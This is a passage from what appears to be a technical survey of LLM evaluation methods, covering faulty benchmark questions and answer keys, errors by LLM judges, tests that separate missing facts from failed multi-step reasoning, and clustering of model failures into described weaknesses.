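In ProbeLLM, between 6.4% and 16.4% of questions were faulty, depending on how much the faults overlap. The share would be 6.4% if the questions with wrong answer keys were the same ones that were unanswerable or ambiguous, and 16.4% if no question had more than one fault. GPT-oss-20b had a measured error rate of 37%, so if every faulty question produced a false failure, between 17% and 44% of its failures could be false.

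The 11 exclusions in MathDuels make its result look better than it is, because they omit problems that GPT-5.4 kept after replacing the author's key. Xu and colleagues later repeated the check with another model on 414 problems. If those are all the problems that triggered a check, every solver was ultimately correct on about 60 of them, because only about 340 of the problems that stayed in the contest still had a solver who got them wrong. That would mean the author's key, or the way it was written, was at fault in roughly one problem in ten.

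Sampling from the failures is also more efficient. In the example with 5% wrong keys and a 10% true error rate, auditing 150 random questions would turn up seven or eight wrong keys, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.5% to 8.5% for the wrong-key rate. Dividing by the measured error rate of 14.5% gives a share of false failures between 10% and 59%. Auditing 50 random failures narrows that range to between 21% and 47%, with a third as many questions to check.

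### When people check only the failures

Researchers have audited human-written test sets in this way. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave questions from 15 older test sets to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. For most of the test sets, faulty questions or answer keys caused more than half of the models' failures.

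Some of the faults are obvious. A question in SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, begins "You had 14 bags with equal number of cookies" and ends by asking how many bags of cookies there are, but the listed answer is 2. A GSM8K problem has ten stalls of cows in one sentence and twenty in the next.

After removing the faulty questions, however, Vendrow and colleagues still found real mistakes on easy ones. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. An examiner is meant to find failures like these, and they had been hidden among the faulty questions.

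Nearly all of a stronger model's apparent failures can be false. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had faculty members and graduate researchers audit six physics test sets, each person working in their own subfield. On three of the sets, the auditors examined 152 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed. The model was at fault in four cases. In the other 148, the error was in the question, the answer key or the grading program.

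On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the corrections. On PRISM-Physics, it rose from 13.0% to 94.6%. The auditors removed the faulty questions, so the scores before and after don't cover the same set.

The figure of 148 out of 152 probably overstates the share of faulty questions among all failures. To save work, the auditors looked only at questions where every one of the model's attempts was marked wrong. This selection favours faulty questions, because a wrong answer key rejects the correct answer every time, while a model with a partial weakness often succeeds on some attempts. The reviewers also saw the model's answers, and a persuasive derivation may have swayed some of them. Even so, a question that a strong model fails on every attempt might reveal a fact it never learned,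 but such questions are also the most likely to be faulty. Examiners can't tell which is the case by asking the same model again.

### Mistakes by the judge

A good question with a correct key can still produce a false failure if the judge misreads the answer. One physics problem in the audit was to find the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P, with a fourth on top. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), and the key was √6P/18. These are equal, but the marking program compares how expressions are written and gave no credit. Mistakes of this kind were the main cause of false failures on the two test sets marked by fixed rules.

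A language model can usually recognise that two expressions are equal, but it makes other mistakes when judging answers. In the 2023 pilot by Bai and colleagues, 18 of GPT-4's 100 verdicts were wrong, and they included both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers. Asked to name the first earthquake early warning system, LLaMA-13B answered "ShakeAlert", and GPT-4 accepted this although the correct answer was Mexico's system. Asked when two-dollar bills "stopped being made", LLaMA answered 1966. The human judges accepted this, but GPT-4 rejected it because the bills are still in print. Bai and colleagues blame GPT-4's lack of knowledge, but here the question is at fault. The United States stopped printing the bills in 1966 and started again ten years later, so both positions are defensible.

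Judging answers is much easier with a reliable answer key. In the ProbeLLM audit, Huang and colleagues found that people agreed with all the judge's verdicts in their sample.

The direction of a judge's mistakes matters as much as their number. Suppose a target model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and two judges each get six verdicts wrong, so both are 94% accurate. The strict judge rejects six correct answers and reports 16 failures, more than a third of them false. The lenient judge accepts six wrong answers and reports only four of the ten real failures.

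This difference is large in practice. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models judge the accuracy of 600 question-answer pairs under various designs. The design rarely affected the judges' accuracy, but detailed prompts lowered their leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching to another model changed it by up to 56.1 points. A reader therefore can't estimate the false failures from the judge's accuracy alone.

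Verdicts can also change when the same judge grades the same answer again. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured an average flip rate of 13.6% for single verdicts with random sampling, or about 14 changed outcomes in a test of 100 questions. Taking the majority of repeated verdicts reduces these flips, but it can't correct a judge that is consistently wrong. For the least stable 28% of questions, it took at least 15 repetitions to reach 90% fidelity.

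Scores on a scale can also be noisy. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found noise of between 0.41 and 1.24 points in benchmarks that language models scored from 0 to 5, while the median improvement reported on such benchmarks was only 0.28. It attributes the noise to scoring each answer separately against a rubric, and found language models more consistent with themselves than human experts were. The noise is a reason for caution about AutoDetect, which counts a score of 3 out of 10 as a failure but not a 4. Cheng and colleagues reduce the risk by telling the judge never to give a wrong answer more than 3, but this doesn't prevent a low score for a correct answer that is badly explained.

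### Checking the questions and what it costs

One remedy is to keep a question only if a strong model's repeated solutions agree, as *Ask-E* does with three attempts. This removes questions that the model can't answer reliably, but it requires three extra solutions per question and doesn't catch a misunderstanding that recurs in all three attempts. It also removes sound questions that are hard for the strong model, which may be the most interesting ones.

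Using a second model as the verifier can catch misunderstandings that the first would repeat. Suppose the verifier rejects 80% of the questions with wrong keys and 2% of the good ones. In the example with 1,000 questions, 10 wrong keys remain, and the share of false failures drops from 34% to about 10%. The verifier also discards 19 good questions. The examiner loses about two of its 95 real failures if those questions are discarded at random, but 19 if the target model fails all of them.

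The verifier should come from a different model family, since models make many of the same mistakes. *Ask Which, Not How Good* found that judges disagreed 2.17 times as much across families as within them, so three judges from one company provide less evidence than three independent judges would.

If the aim is only to remove false failures, it is enough to check the questions whose answers don't match their keys, because a matching answer can't be a false failure. In the same example, 855 of the 1,000 answers match, which leaves 145 questions to check.

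MathDuels works this way, and GPT-5.4 receives both the disputed answers and the reasoning behind them. The contest also stops authors from benefiting from their own mistakes. If an author's answer key was wrong, the problem can't add more to the author's rating than the average of the problems the author answered correctly.

Xu and colleagues tested this check by repeating it with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two verifiers made the same decision about excluding a problem in 97.5% of cases, mostly because nearly all the problems were fine. They disagreed on about ten of the 414 problems, almost as many as the 11 that GPT-5.4 excluded. Their agreement on the right answers is more convincing, since they differed on only two of the problems that both had kept. Each verifier was wrong once, and a majority vote after two more attempts corrected both errors.

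Human review of the failures is the most reliable option, but it gets more expensive as the questions get harder. Crowd workers can compare a history answer with a Wikipedia paragraph, but the physics audit needed specialists. Even with a large team, Ansari and colleagues lacked the people and expertise to cover more than 56 of the 70 problems in CritPt, the hardest set. A sensible compromise is to have a second model check every failure and people review a random sample of the failures it accepts.

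In an adaptive search, the timing of the check matters too. A check at the end can remove the 100 false failures from the broken topic, but by then the examiner has used half its questions there. Checking each failure before adding it to the search history would have exposed the broken topic after a few questions.

Reviewing only failures restores credit for correct answers that the judge rejected, but misses wrong answers that it accepted, such as "ShakeAlert", so the corrected error rate will tend to be too low. Anyone who wants an error rate as well as a list of weaknesses also has to check a random sample of the answers marked correct.

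## Telling a missing fact from failed reasoning

An audit can confirm that a failure is real without showing its cause. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) uses questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Suppose a target model answers francium, which is element 87. The model may have Tesla's age at death wrong, think that element 86 is francium, or know both facts but fail to combine them.

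Missing facts and failed reasoning need different fixes. A search tool can supply a fact that a model lacks, but it won't help much if the model can't use the facts it already has. An examiner can often find the cause of a wrong answer by asking a few more questions.

### Asking about each step

The examiner can then ask for Tesla's age at death and, in a separate conversation, for the name of element 86. The element question has to include the correct number, because otherwise a mistake about Tesla's age would make both answers wrong. If the model answers 87 and radon, it knows the element, and the wrong age explains its original answer. If it gets both right, it probably failed to combine the two facts. It may also have made a random error, so the examiner should repeat the original question a few times.

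Over a whole set of questions, the accuracy on each step predicts the accuracy on the complete question. If a model gets 90% of the first steps and 80% of the second steps right, and its errors are independent, then

predicted accuracy = 0.90 × 0.80 = 72%

Suppose the model answers only 45% of the complete questions correctly, 27 points below the 72% expected if errors on the two steps were independent. Errors on the individual steps can't fully explain this gap, even if they aren't independent. The model gets one step wrong on 10% of the questions and the other on 20%, so at most 30% of the questions contain a step it gets wrong. It therefore gets both steps right on at least 70%, which means that on at least 25 of every 100 questions it can do both steps but still answers the complete question incorrectly.

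A result above 80% would be odd too, because the model would have to reach some correct answers without being able to do one of the steps. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) describes how this can happen. When asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model may answer "United States" because her name often appears near those words in its training data. The paper excludes questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in that data.

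A model can also answer a two-step question correctly but get the first step wrong when asked it separately. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B two documents for each question, so it didn't have to recall any facts. One question was which government position the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell* later held. One document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and the other says that Temple was chief of protocol. When the question was in Chinese and at least one document was in another language, the model got the first step wrong and the second step right in 33% of the cases where it answered the full question correctly. With everything in English, the figure was 7%.

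Meng and colleagues removed questions that the models could answer from one document alone, so Gemma presumably used the first document even though it could not state what it had found there. A wrong answer to a single step is therefore weaker evidence of a missing fact than it seems.

### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Press and colleagues introduced the term "compositionality gap" to measure how often a model fails to combine facts it knows. The gap is the share of multi-step questions that a model gets wrong, among those for which it answers every step correctly. In the example above, the gap is 27/72, or 37.5%, if the errors are independent and the model never takes a shortcut. Press and colleagues found such a gap in the GPT-3 models, using questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts.

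Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap again on newer models. Their four main tasks included going from a book to its author's year of birth and from a park to the capital of its country. For Llama 3, the gap fell from 72% with 1 billion parameters to 39% with 405 billion, but it did not improve between 70 billion and 405 billion. Models that reason before answering had smaller gaps: 18% for o4-mini, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3.

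The exact figures depend on the prompt. The models got ten examples, such as a book title followed by a year, and had to infer the task from them. Some may not have realised that the year was the author's year of birth, which would count as a failure to combine facts.

Greenblatt tested models more strictly by having them answer without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-step questions and 3.9% of three-step questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%. Gemini's figures are less certain because its reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt had to use a workaround. Still, the improvement since GPT-4 is large, and newer models may well do better.

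These models seem to fail partly because they need more computation before they answer. Appending the numbers from 1 to 300 to the question raised Gemini's accuracy on two-step questions from 46% to 60%, even though the numbers give the model no useful information.

Models are better at adding two facts than at using one fact to look up another. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time on sums like the atomic number of uranium plus Euler's age at death. On two-step questions like the one about Tesla, it scored below the 31% that Opus 4 got. The two sets of questions use somewhat different facts, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the difficulty is in using the first fact to look up the second. An examiner can therefore use addition as a further check. If a model correctly adds Tesla's age at death to the atomic number of radon, it can recall both numbers within one answer.

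Meng and colleagues measure the share of a model's *wrong* answers for which it got both steps right, and found up to 18%. In the example with 45% accuracy, that share would be 27/55, or 49%, while the compositionality gap is 37.5%. Both measures count the same failures but divide by different totals, so 18% on one is not comparable to 18% on the other.

They also tried to fix these failures. Telling the model to think step by step helped only partly. Giving it the intermediate questions raised its average score on these cases from 7% to 40%, on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. This suggests that the model often had trouble working out what the steps were.

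### Supplying the fact

The examiner can also tell the model that Tesla died at 86 and ask the original question again. If it now answers radon, the age was the obstacle. If it still answers francium, the examiner can add that radon is element 86. If it fails even then, a missing fact is very unlikely to be the cause.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran this test on science questions in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*. They had DeepSeek-R1 work through each question, extracted the general facts from its reasoning, and gave those facts to smaller models along with the question. On GPQA, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 28% to 44%, and Qwen2.5 7B from 35% to 47%. Facts extracted from the small models' own reasoning made almost no difference.

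Versions of the two models trained to reason at greater length scored only 36% to 42% without the added facts, so the right facts helped more than the extra training did. Even with the facts, the original models got more than half the questions wrong. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to limits in reasoning, although DeepSeek-R1 may also have left out something important or been wrong.

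The improvement doesn't prove that the small models lacked the facts, because a list of relevant facts also shows which facts to use. Li, Liu and colleagues tested this with a version of Qwen that they had further trained only on mathematics. They extracted the facts it used on MMLU-Pro questions and asked the original Qwen about them directly. The original recalled 82.5% of them, and the mathematics version 81.5%. Yet the original scored 63.7% on the questions when given these facts, compared with 59.0% when given facts from its own reasoning. So it could recall most of the facts when asked directly, but hadn't done so when it needed them to answer the questions.

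This is less of a problem with the Tesla question, which specifies exactly which facts are needed. In a physics problem, the model has to work out which law applies. If supplying the law improves the answer, the examiner should therefore also ask about the law directly, in a fresh conversation.

### Keeping the steps and changing the facts

An examiner can also keep the chain of reasoning and invent the facts. It might tell the weaker model that Ilse Varro died at 41 and that card 41 in a certain game is the Heron, then ask which card's number equals Varro's age at death. The weaker model can't have memorised any of this. If the question is clearly worded and the model still fails, it has trouble with the chain of reasoning.

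A correct answer is less informative to the examiner, because a model can follow a chain of facts perfectly when the prompt supplies them and still fail when it has to recall them. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables containing every fact it might need. When the prompt repeated the tables and the question, the model answered all the two-step and three-step questions correctly without written reasoning, and more than 75% of the four-step ones. It failed most two-step questions when it had to answer from memory.

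Researchers have to train invented facts into a model before they can test its recall of them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) did this with Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. When answering without written reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. Facts learned this way seem to behave differently from those learned in the original training, so a failure with two invented facts doesn't show that the model would fail with two real ones.

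A version of this test can use real facts from science. In *IsoSci*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) built 144 pairs of problems. The two problems in each pair come from different sciences but are meant to need the same steps. One pair asks for the pressure of a gas and the acidity of a solution. Both require the model to recall a formula, insert the numbers and calculate. If the model solves only one of the two, the researchers conclude that it lacks the knowledge for the other.

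They used the pairs to find out why reasoning improves models' performance. They compared five reasoning setups with standard ones and found 69 cases in which reasoning helped with a pair. In 63 of these (91.3%), it helped with only one of the two problems. They concluded that reasoning mainly helps models find facts, though they call the 91.3% figure an upper bound.

The 91.3% figure is not very informative, even as an upper bound. In the two comparisons that used the same model with reasoning switched on and off, reasoning corrected 29 wrong answers and made 29 correct ones wrong, as one would expect if the changes were mostly chance. Random changes would rarely correct both problems in a pair, so they would also produce a high percentage.

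The steps in two paired problems also aren't always equally hard. The acidity problem needs a square root and a logarithm, while the gas problem needs only multiplication and division. A model that solves only the gas problem may know both formulas but have trouble with the logarithm. Paired problems are still useful if the calculations match and the examiner also asks for each formula separately.

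### Facts that a model stores but can't recall

Suppose the target model wrongly says that Tesla died at 87. It may never have learned his age at death, or it may have stored the right age and failed to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) presents a way to tell these two cases apart without looking inside the model.

They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model has stored a fact, they give it the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. The model either completes the sentence or answers a question about the fact. To test recall, they ask four questions without the passage, two in each direction. For example, they might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and also which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model answers each question eight times. If g(q) is the share of correct answers to question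 q, then

stored: g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two passage tests

known: g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored between 95% and 98% of the facts, but when they answered without thinking first, they failed the recall test for roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts. The test is strict, because a model that can name the club but not the band fails it. Asking only one question about each fact would reveal fewer failures.

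Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of rephrasing the question in 104 statistical comparisons. Reversing the question mattered more. GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When the weaker model answers wrongly, the examiner should therefore try the reverse question as well as a rewording.

Multiple-choice questions are more revealing. Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the models had four options to choose from, so the models could recognise answers that they couldn't produce. Some of their correct answers may have been guesses. A model that guesses has a 25% chance of being right once, but only about a 3% chance of being right at least five times out of eight. Shuffling the options and repeating the question therefore rules out most lucky guesses, though a model could still do well by eliminating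 the same implausible options each time.

Obscure facts were harder to recall even when models had stored them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed pages but could recall only 63.3% of those, while it had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed pages and could recall 84.6% of those. So failing a question about an obscure topic is poor evidence that a model never learned the answer.

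Repeated sampling sometimes produces a stored fact, but even many wrong answers don't prove that the fact is missing. *Inside-Out* (2025) measured knowledge from models' internal workings and found cases in which a model had perfect knowledge of the right answer by that measure but almost never produced it, even over a very large number of attempts.

### Allowing more thinking

With thinking on, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed the recall test for only 11% to 12% of the facts. In models built to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly. It recovered at most 20% of the facts that the model hadn't stored.

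Thinking can help a model remember a simple fact, such as where a band first played. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Thinking to Recall*, that it lets models produce simple facts they otherwise almost never produce. One way it helps is by having the model write down related facts, but if the model invents one of these, its final answer is more likely to be wrong.

Li, Liu and colleagues instead take a benefit from thinking as a sign that a question needs reasoning. They collected 1,260 science questions that o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong with little thinking and right with a lot. People who checked a sample attributed 90% of the wrong answers to insufficient reasoning. That is plausible for science problems with many steps, but the same method applied to trivia would select facts that are hard to recall. Before drawing a conclusion from the effect of thinking, an examiner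 needs to know whether the model can answer each step without thinking.

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that, by default, reasoning models don't reason as well as they can about factual questions. An examiner should therefore ask the model to think step by step, even if it already reasons without being asked.

### Putting the tests together

A model can appear to lack a fact when it has the information it needs but doesn't reliably use it in quick answers. Suppose the target model names radon as element 86 but gives Tesla's age at death as 87. It answers the full question correctly when the examiner supplies the correct age, and it also solves the puzzle about Ilse Varro. Those results alone suggest a missing fact. But when the examiner offers 84, 85, 86 and 87 as possible ages, the model picks 86 in seven of eight attempts. When asked to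 think first, it writes that Tesla was born in July 1856 and died in January 1943, before his birthday that year, and answers radon.

Other results would have pointed elsewhere.

| Follow-up | Result | Likely cause of the failure | What else to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for Tesla's age and for element 86 separately | One answer is wrong | That fact is missing or hard to recall | The model may use a fact that it can't state |
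| | Both are right | The model didn't combine the facts | It may have slipped once |
| Supply Tesla's age and ask again | The answer is now right | The age was the obstacle | In less explicit questions, the hint also shows which fact matters |
| | The answer is still wrong | The element or the chain is the obstacle | The model may trust its memory over the prompt |
| Use invented facts in the prompt | The answer is wrong | The model can't follow the chain | The wording may be confusing |
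| | The answer is right, but the real chain fails although the model knows both facts | The model has trouble chaining facts from memory | It may do well if it can write out the steps |
| Reverse the question, offer choices or sample many times | The right age appears repeatedly | The model stores the age but has trouble recalling it | It may have guessed, eliminated options or calculated the age |
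| | The right age never appears | The fact is probably missing | Some stored facts almost never appear |
| Ask the model to think first | The answer is now right | The model needed time to recall or combine the facts | Only the separate questions show which |

Each test should run several times, because one changed answer can be due to chance. The separate questions also take little work to prepare in advance. An examiner that builds a problem out of smaller ones, as Patel and colleagues' system does, already has a question and an answer key for every step.

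### Do low scores on analysis show weak reasoning?

Bai and colleagues used a less direct approach, comparing scores by type of question. GPT-4, which also wrote the questions and graded the answers, sorted the questions by whether they required a fact, an explanation or an analysis, such as a comparison. The table gives the percentage of answers that received full marks. LLaMA is a base model, and Vicuna-13B is LLaMA-13B after further training on 70,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT.

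| Model | Recall | Explanation | Analysis | All questions | Follow-up round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B, no sample answers | 72.3 | 23.7 | 11.2 | 29.5 | – |
| LLaMA-13B, five sample answers | 83.9 | 53.2 | 38.1 | 54.3 | 43.1 |
| LLaMA-65B, five sample answers | 88.2 | 62.7 | 48.1 | 62.9 | 53.2 |
| Vicuna-13B | 89.9 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 96.5 | 92.4 |
| ChatGPT | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 100 |

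LLaMA-65B scores 88.2% on recall but 48.1% on analysis, which could reflect how it writes its answers as well as how it reasons. Vicuna does better on analysis than on recall. It beats LLaMA-13B with five sample answers by 6 points on recall and 60 on analysis. Vicuna more likely learned from its 70,000 training conversations to write the sort of answer that gets full marks than to reason that much better.

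The effect of the sample answers supports this. They raised LLaMA-13B's score on analysis from 11.2% to 38.1% without any training. Full marks also depended on how completely an answer covered the question, and the models differed far more in completeness than in factual accuracy. A short, correct answer could therefore lose marks, especially on an analysis question with many possible points.

GPT-4's preference for some writing styles may have contributed too. Bai and colleagues had ChatGPT reword Vicuna's answers, and human annotators picked 100 rewordings that were as good as the originals. GPT-4 tended to prefer the reworded versions. It was choosing between two answers, so we can't use this result to work out how many of the 60 points are due to style. Someone could measure that by rewriting LLaMA's answers in Vicuna's style, without adding content, and having GPT-4 mark them again.

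These questions would be a poor test of reasoning even with a perfectly fair judge. A model can answer the one about how divorce affects children by repeating what it has read in many articles. A question about Tesla's age and an element is far simpler, but it requires the model to use one fact to find another.

The follow-up round has similar problems. GPT-4 wrote a new question based on each of 1,000 answers that had received full marks, and the target model saw only the new question. LLaMA-65B got full marks on 53.2% of these, compared with 62.9% in the first round. The drop may show that its knowledge was shallow, since one would expect it to do better than usual on topics where it had just given a perfect answer. But the drop may also reflect the type of question, because the follow-up to a factual question may ask for an explanation, as in the silicon example, and LLaMA rarely got full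 marks for explanations. Follow-ups with short, definite answers would measure depth of knowledge better.

### What each way of writing questions finds

Questions written from documents mostly expose problems with facts. When an examiner turns a sentence from Wikipedia into a question, the target model has to produce the fact but needs little reasoning. The results on stored facts suggest that when the strongest models fail such questions, it is mostly because they can't recall a fact they have stored. AutoBencher keeps only topics with popular articles, and these models have probably stored the facts in them. Failures in Song and colleagues' search are somewhat better evidence of missing facts, because the questions are multiple choice and the model fails to recognise the answer even when it is shown.

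Computed and composed problems mostly expose failures of reasoning. School arithmetic needs very few facts, and nearly every model knows them. Longer chains leave more room for mistakes in planning or in keeping track of earlier results. The difficulty usually isn't the arithmetic itself, since running code removed few of the errors in MathDuels. Patel and colleagues' reading questions also mostly expose reasoning failures, because the documents contain all the information the model needs.

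Some examiners write questions that require both a fact and reasoning. Huang and colleagues' examiner has web search and Python, so it can ask for a calculation based on a recent figure. A target model without these tools may fail because it has never seen the figure, in which case the error doesn't show whether it can calculate. Separate follow-ups are most useful for these questions.

### Where the distinction breaks down

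In the Tesla example, the wrong age was a mistake in reasoning. Subtracting 1856 from 1943 gives 87, but the model has to remember that Tesla died before his birthday that year. A model may have stored his age as a fact, or it may calculate the age from the dates. This can also affect the test for stored facts, because a model can calculate the age from a passage that mentions both dates. Calderon and colleagues try to prevent such inferences by switching thinking off and leaving out facts that are easy to guess.

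A question that takes two steps for one model may take only one for another. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for signs of the intermediate answer inside Llama 3 3B while it answered two-step questions correctly. When the model gave the Spanish for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite appeared inside it before the Spanish answer. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no sign of the director. The model may have learned a direct connection between the film and the year. If so, a wrong year could mean that the model lacks that connection, even though the question seems to test whether it can combine two facts.

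The same difficulty arises in mathematics. A model that fails to find an integral may not have learned the substitution it needs, or may have learned it but fail to recognize that it applies. An examiner can ask about the substitution by name, but doing so gives the model most of the hint it would need to find the integral.

A model sometimes has a fact but can't combine it with another. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) tested models on people who hadn't appeared in the combined questions used in training. Even when a model could name a person's friend and separately give the friend's birthday, it mostly failed when asked in one question for the birthday of that person's friend.

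Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a likely reason why models can know two facts but fail to combine them. They trained small models from scratch on artificial facts, and the models learned each individual fact and some two-step chains. The models could complete a new chain if its second fact had already been the second step of another chain in training. They always failed if they had seen that fact only on its own.

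A language model processes its input in layers, one after another. The lower layers found the first answer, and the upper layers then had to look up the second fact. But when the models learned a fact in isolation, the lower layers looked it up and the upper layers only learned to output the result, so the fact was missing from the upper layers, where the second step needed it.

Zhang and colleagues then trained only the models' upper layers on the same single facts, which the models already knew, without any chains. The models became much better at the chains they had failed, even though those failures had looked like failures of reasoning.

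## Grouping single failures into described weaknesses

Follow-up questions can explain a single wrong answer, but a search produces so many that examining each one would be tedious. In ProbeLLM's main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 293 of 500 questions wrong. Huang and colleagues sorted about 150 of these failures into 11 groups, each with a short description. The remaining failures did not fit any group.

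One of the published descriptions is about database design. The examiner asked a target model to design the tables for a library so that the same fact never has to be changed in two places. The model created a separate table for authors but also left an author column in the table of books, so a librarian who corrects an author's name has to change it in both tables. According to the description, the model writes plausible designs that break the rules against this kind of duplication.

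### From wrong answers to clusters

ProbeLLM gets from failures to descriptions in four steps:

1. GPT-5.2 compares the target model's answer with the answer key and describes the error in words.
2. The system joins the question and the error description into one text, and an embedding model turns that text into a vector.
3. A clustering program called HDBSCAN looks for regions where many vectors lie close together. Each dense region becomes a cluster, and the program labels isolated vectors as noise.
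4. A language model reads selected cases from each cluster and writes the description.

Without the error description, failures would mostly cluster by topic, like the two groups in Song and colleagues' study that both involved trouble with chronology. An embedding of the question alone places an art history question answered with a wrong date near other art questions, far from a medical question answered with a wrong date.

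Adding the error helps, but the topic still counts. Suppose a vector has one number for each topic (art or medicine) and one for each kind of error (wrong date or wrong name). A wrong date in art is then (1, 0, 1, 0), a wrong date in medicine (0, 1, 1, 0) and a wrong name in art (1, 0, 0, 1). The cosine similarities are

| Pair of failures | Question only | Question and error | Error counted double |
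|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date in art, wrong date in medicine | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Wrong date in art, wrong name in art | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

With equal weights, a shared topic affects the grouping as much as a shared mistake. Real embeddings don't separate the two so neatly, and ProbeLLM leaves the balance to the embedding model. Topics still seem to have a lot of influence. For example, one cluster of GPT-5.2's failures centres on hyperfine splitting, a subject in spectroscopy, which identifies the topic but not the kind of mistake the model makes.

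Other systems group failures without vectors. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025), a model describes each error and then either assigns it to an existing error type or creates a new one. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) uses a similar procedure, with instructions to group failures by mechanism rather than by topic or wording. This gives the researcher more control over what counts as similar. However, the first few failures shape the list of types, so reading the same failures in a different order could produce different groups.

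### Why the description needs successes

If a cluster is small, ProbeLLM shows all its failures to the model that writes the description. For a larger cluster, it picks a few failures near the centre and a few at the edge. It pairs each failure at the edge with the most similar question that the target model answered correctly.

Showing a model the target's successes as well as its failures can keep it from describing a weakness too broadly. Suppose a cluster contains only versions of the reliability study's sugar-and-water problem with some number of teaspoons to 1 cup. A model given only these failures might report that the target can't handle ratios, but the target would correctly answer most new questions written from that description. If the model is also shown that the target solves the version with 2 cups, it has to find a narrower description, and it may identify that the target converts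 the single cup into teaspoons.

Huang and colleagues present this as the intuition behind their design and don't compare descriptions written with and without the successes. If the most similar success differs from the failure in several ways, comparing the two doesn't show which difference matters.

A description can still combine unrelated mistakes. The one about databases covers both duplicated columns and rules that look up other tables in a place where most database systems don't allow it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) assigns two incidents to the same failure mode if the same specific mechanism would detect or prevent both. A check for duplicated columns wouldn't catch an invalid rule, so by this test the description contains two failure modes. The description also suggests that the model was copying common templates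 without checking them, but the answers alone can't confirm this.

### Noise rates and human ratings

The noise rate is the share of cases that HDBSCAN assigns to no cluster. For ProbeLLM, it ranged from 31.7% with Grok 4.1 Fast as the target model to 50.5% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Huang and colleagues measured AutoDetect's noise rate only on Llama 3.1 8B, where it was 60.9%, compared with 37.0% for ProbeLLM.

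A case counts as noise if it has few close neighbours. ProbeLLM interprets AutoDetect's higher noise rate as a sign of spurious discoveries, but a real, unusual failure would also count as noise, while thirty variations of one broken question would form a dense cluster. ProbeLLM deliberately writes variations of failed questions, which should lower its noise rate whether or not the failures are real.

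The clusters also depend on the program's settings. Huang and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings and looked at pairs of failures that shared a cluster in at least one of them. On average, such a pair shared a cluster in 55% to 82% of the combinations, depending on the target model. They call this highly stable, which is too strong for the lower figure. The number of weaknesses the system reports for a model is therefore only approximate.

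Five computer science students then judged the results. In one test, they saw four failures from one cluster and one from another, and had to pick the one that didn't belong. They succeeded 93.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The clusters clearly differ from one another, but topic alone could often be enough to identify the odd one out.

The students also rated the descriptions from 1 to 5, with averages of 4.27 for faithfulness to the failures, 4.37 for specificity and 4.47 for usefulness. These are good ratings, but the students compared each description with failures from the cluster it came from, so the ratings don't show how well the descriptions predict which new questions the model will fail.

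### Sorting a test set by ability

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from an existing test set and a model's results on it. GPT-4o-mini reads each question with its solution and describes the skill the question requires, leaving out its details. The system embeds these descriptions and divides them into two to ten clusters, then keeps dividing each cluster until it reaches single questions. GPT-4o-mini names each branch of the resulting tree by summarising the branches below it.

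The target model's results come in only at the next stage, when the system looks for weak branches. The user chooses an accuracy threshold τ. If the model gets k of a branch's n questions right, the system calculates

p = probability of k or fewer correct answers out of n, if the true accuracy were τ

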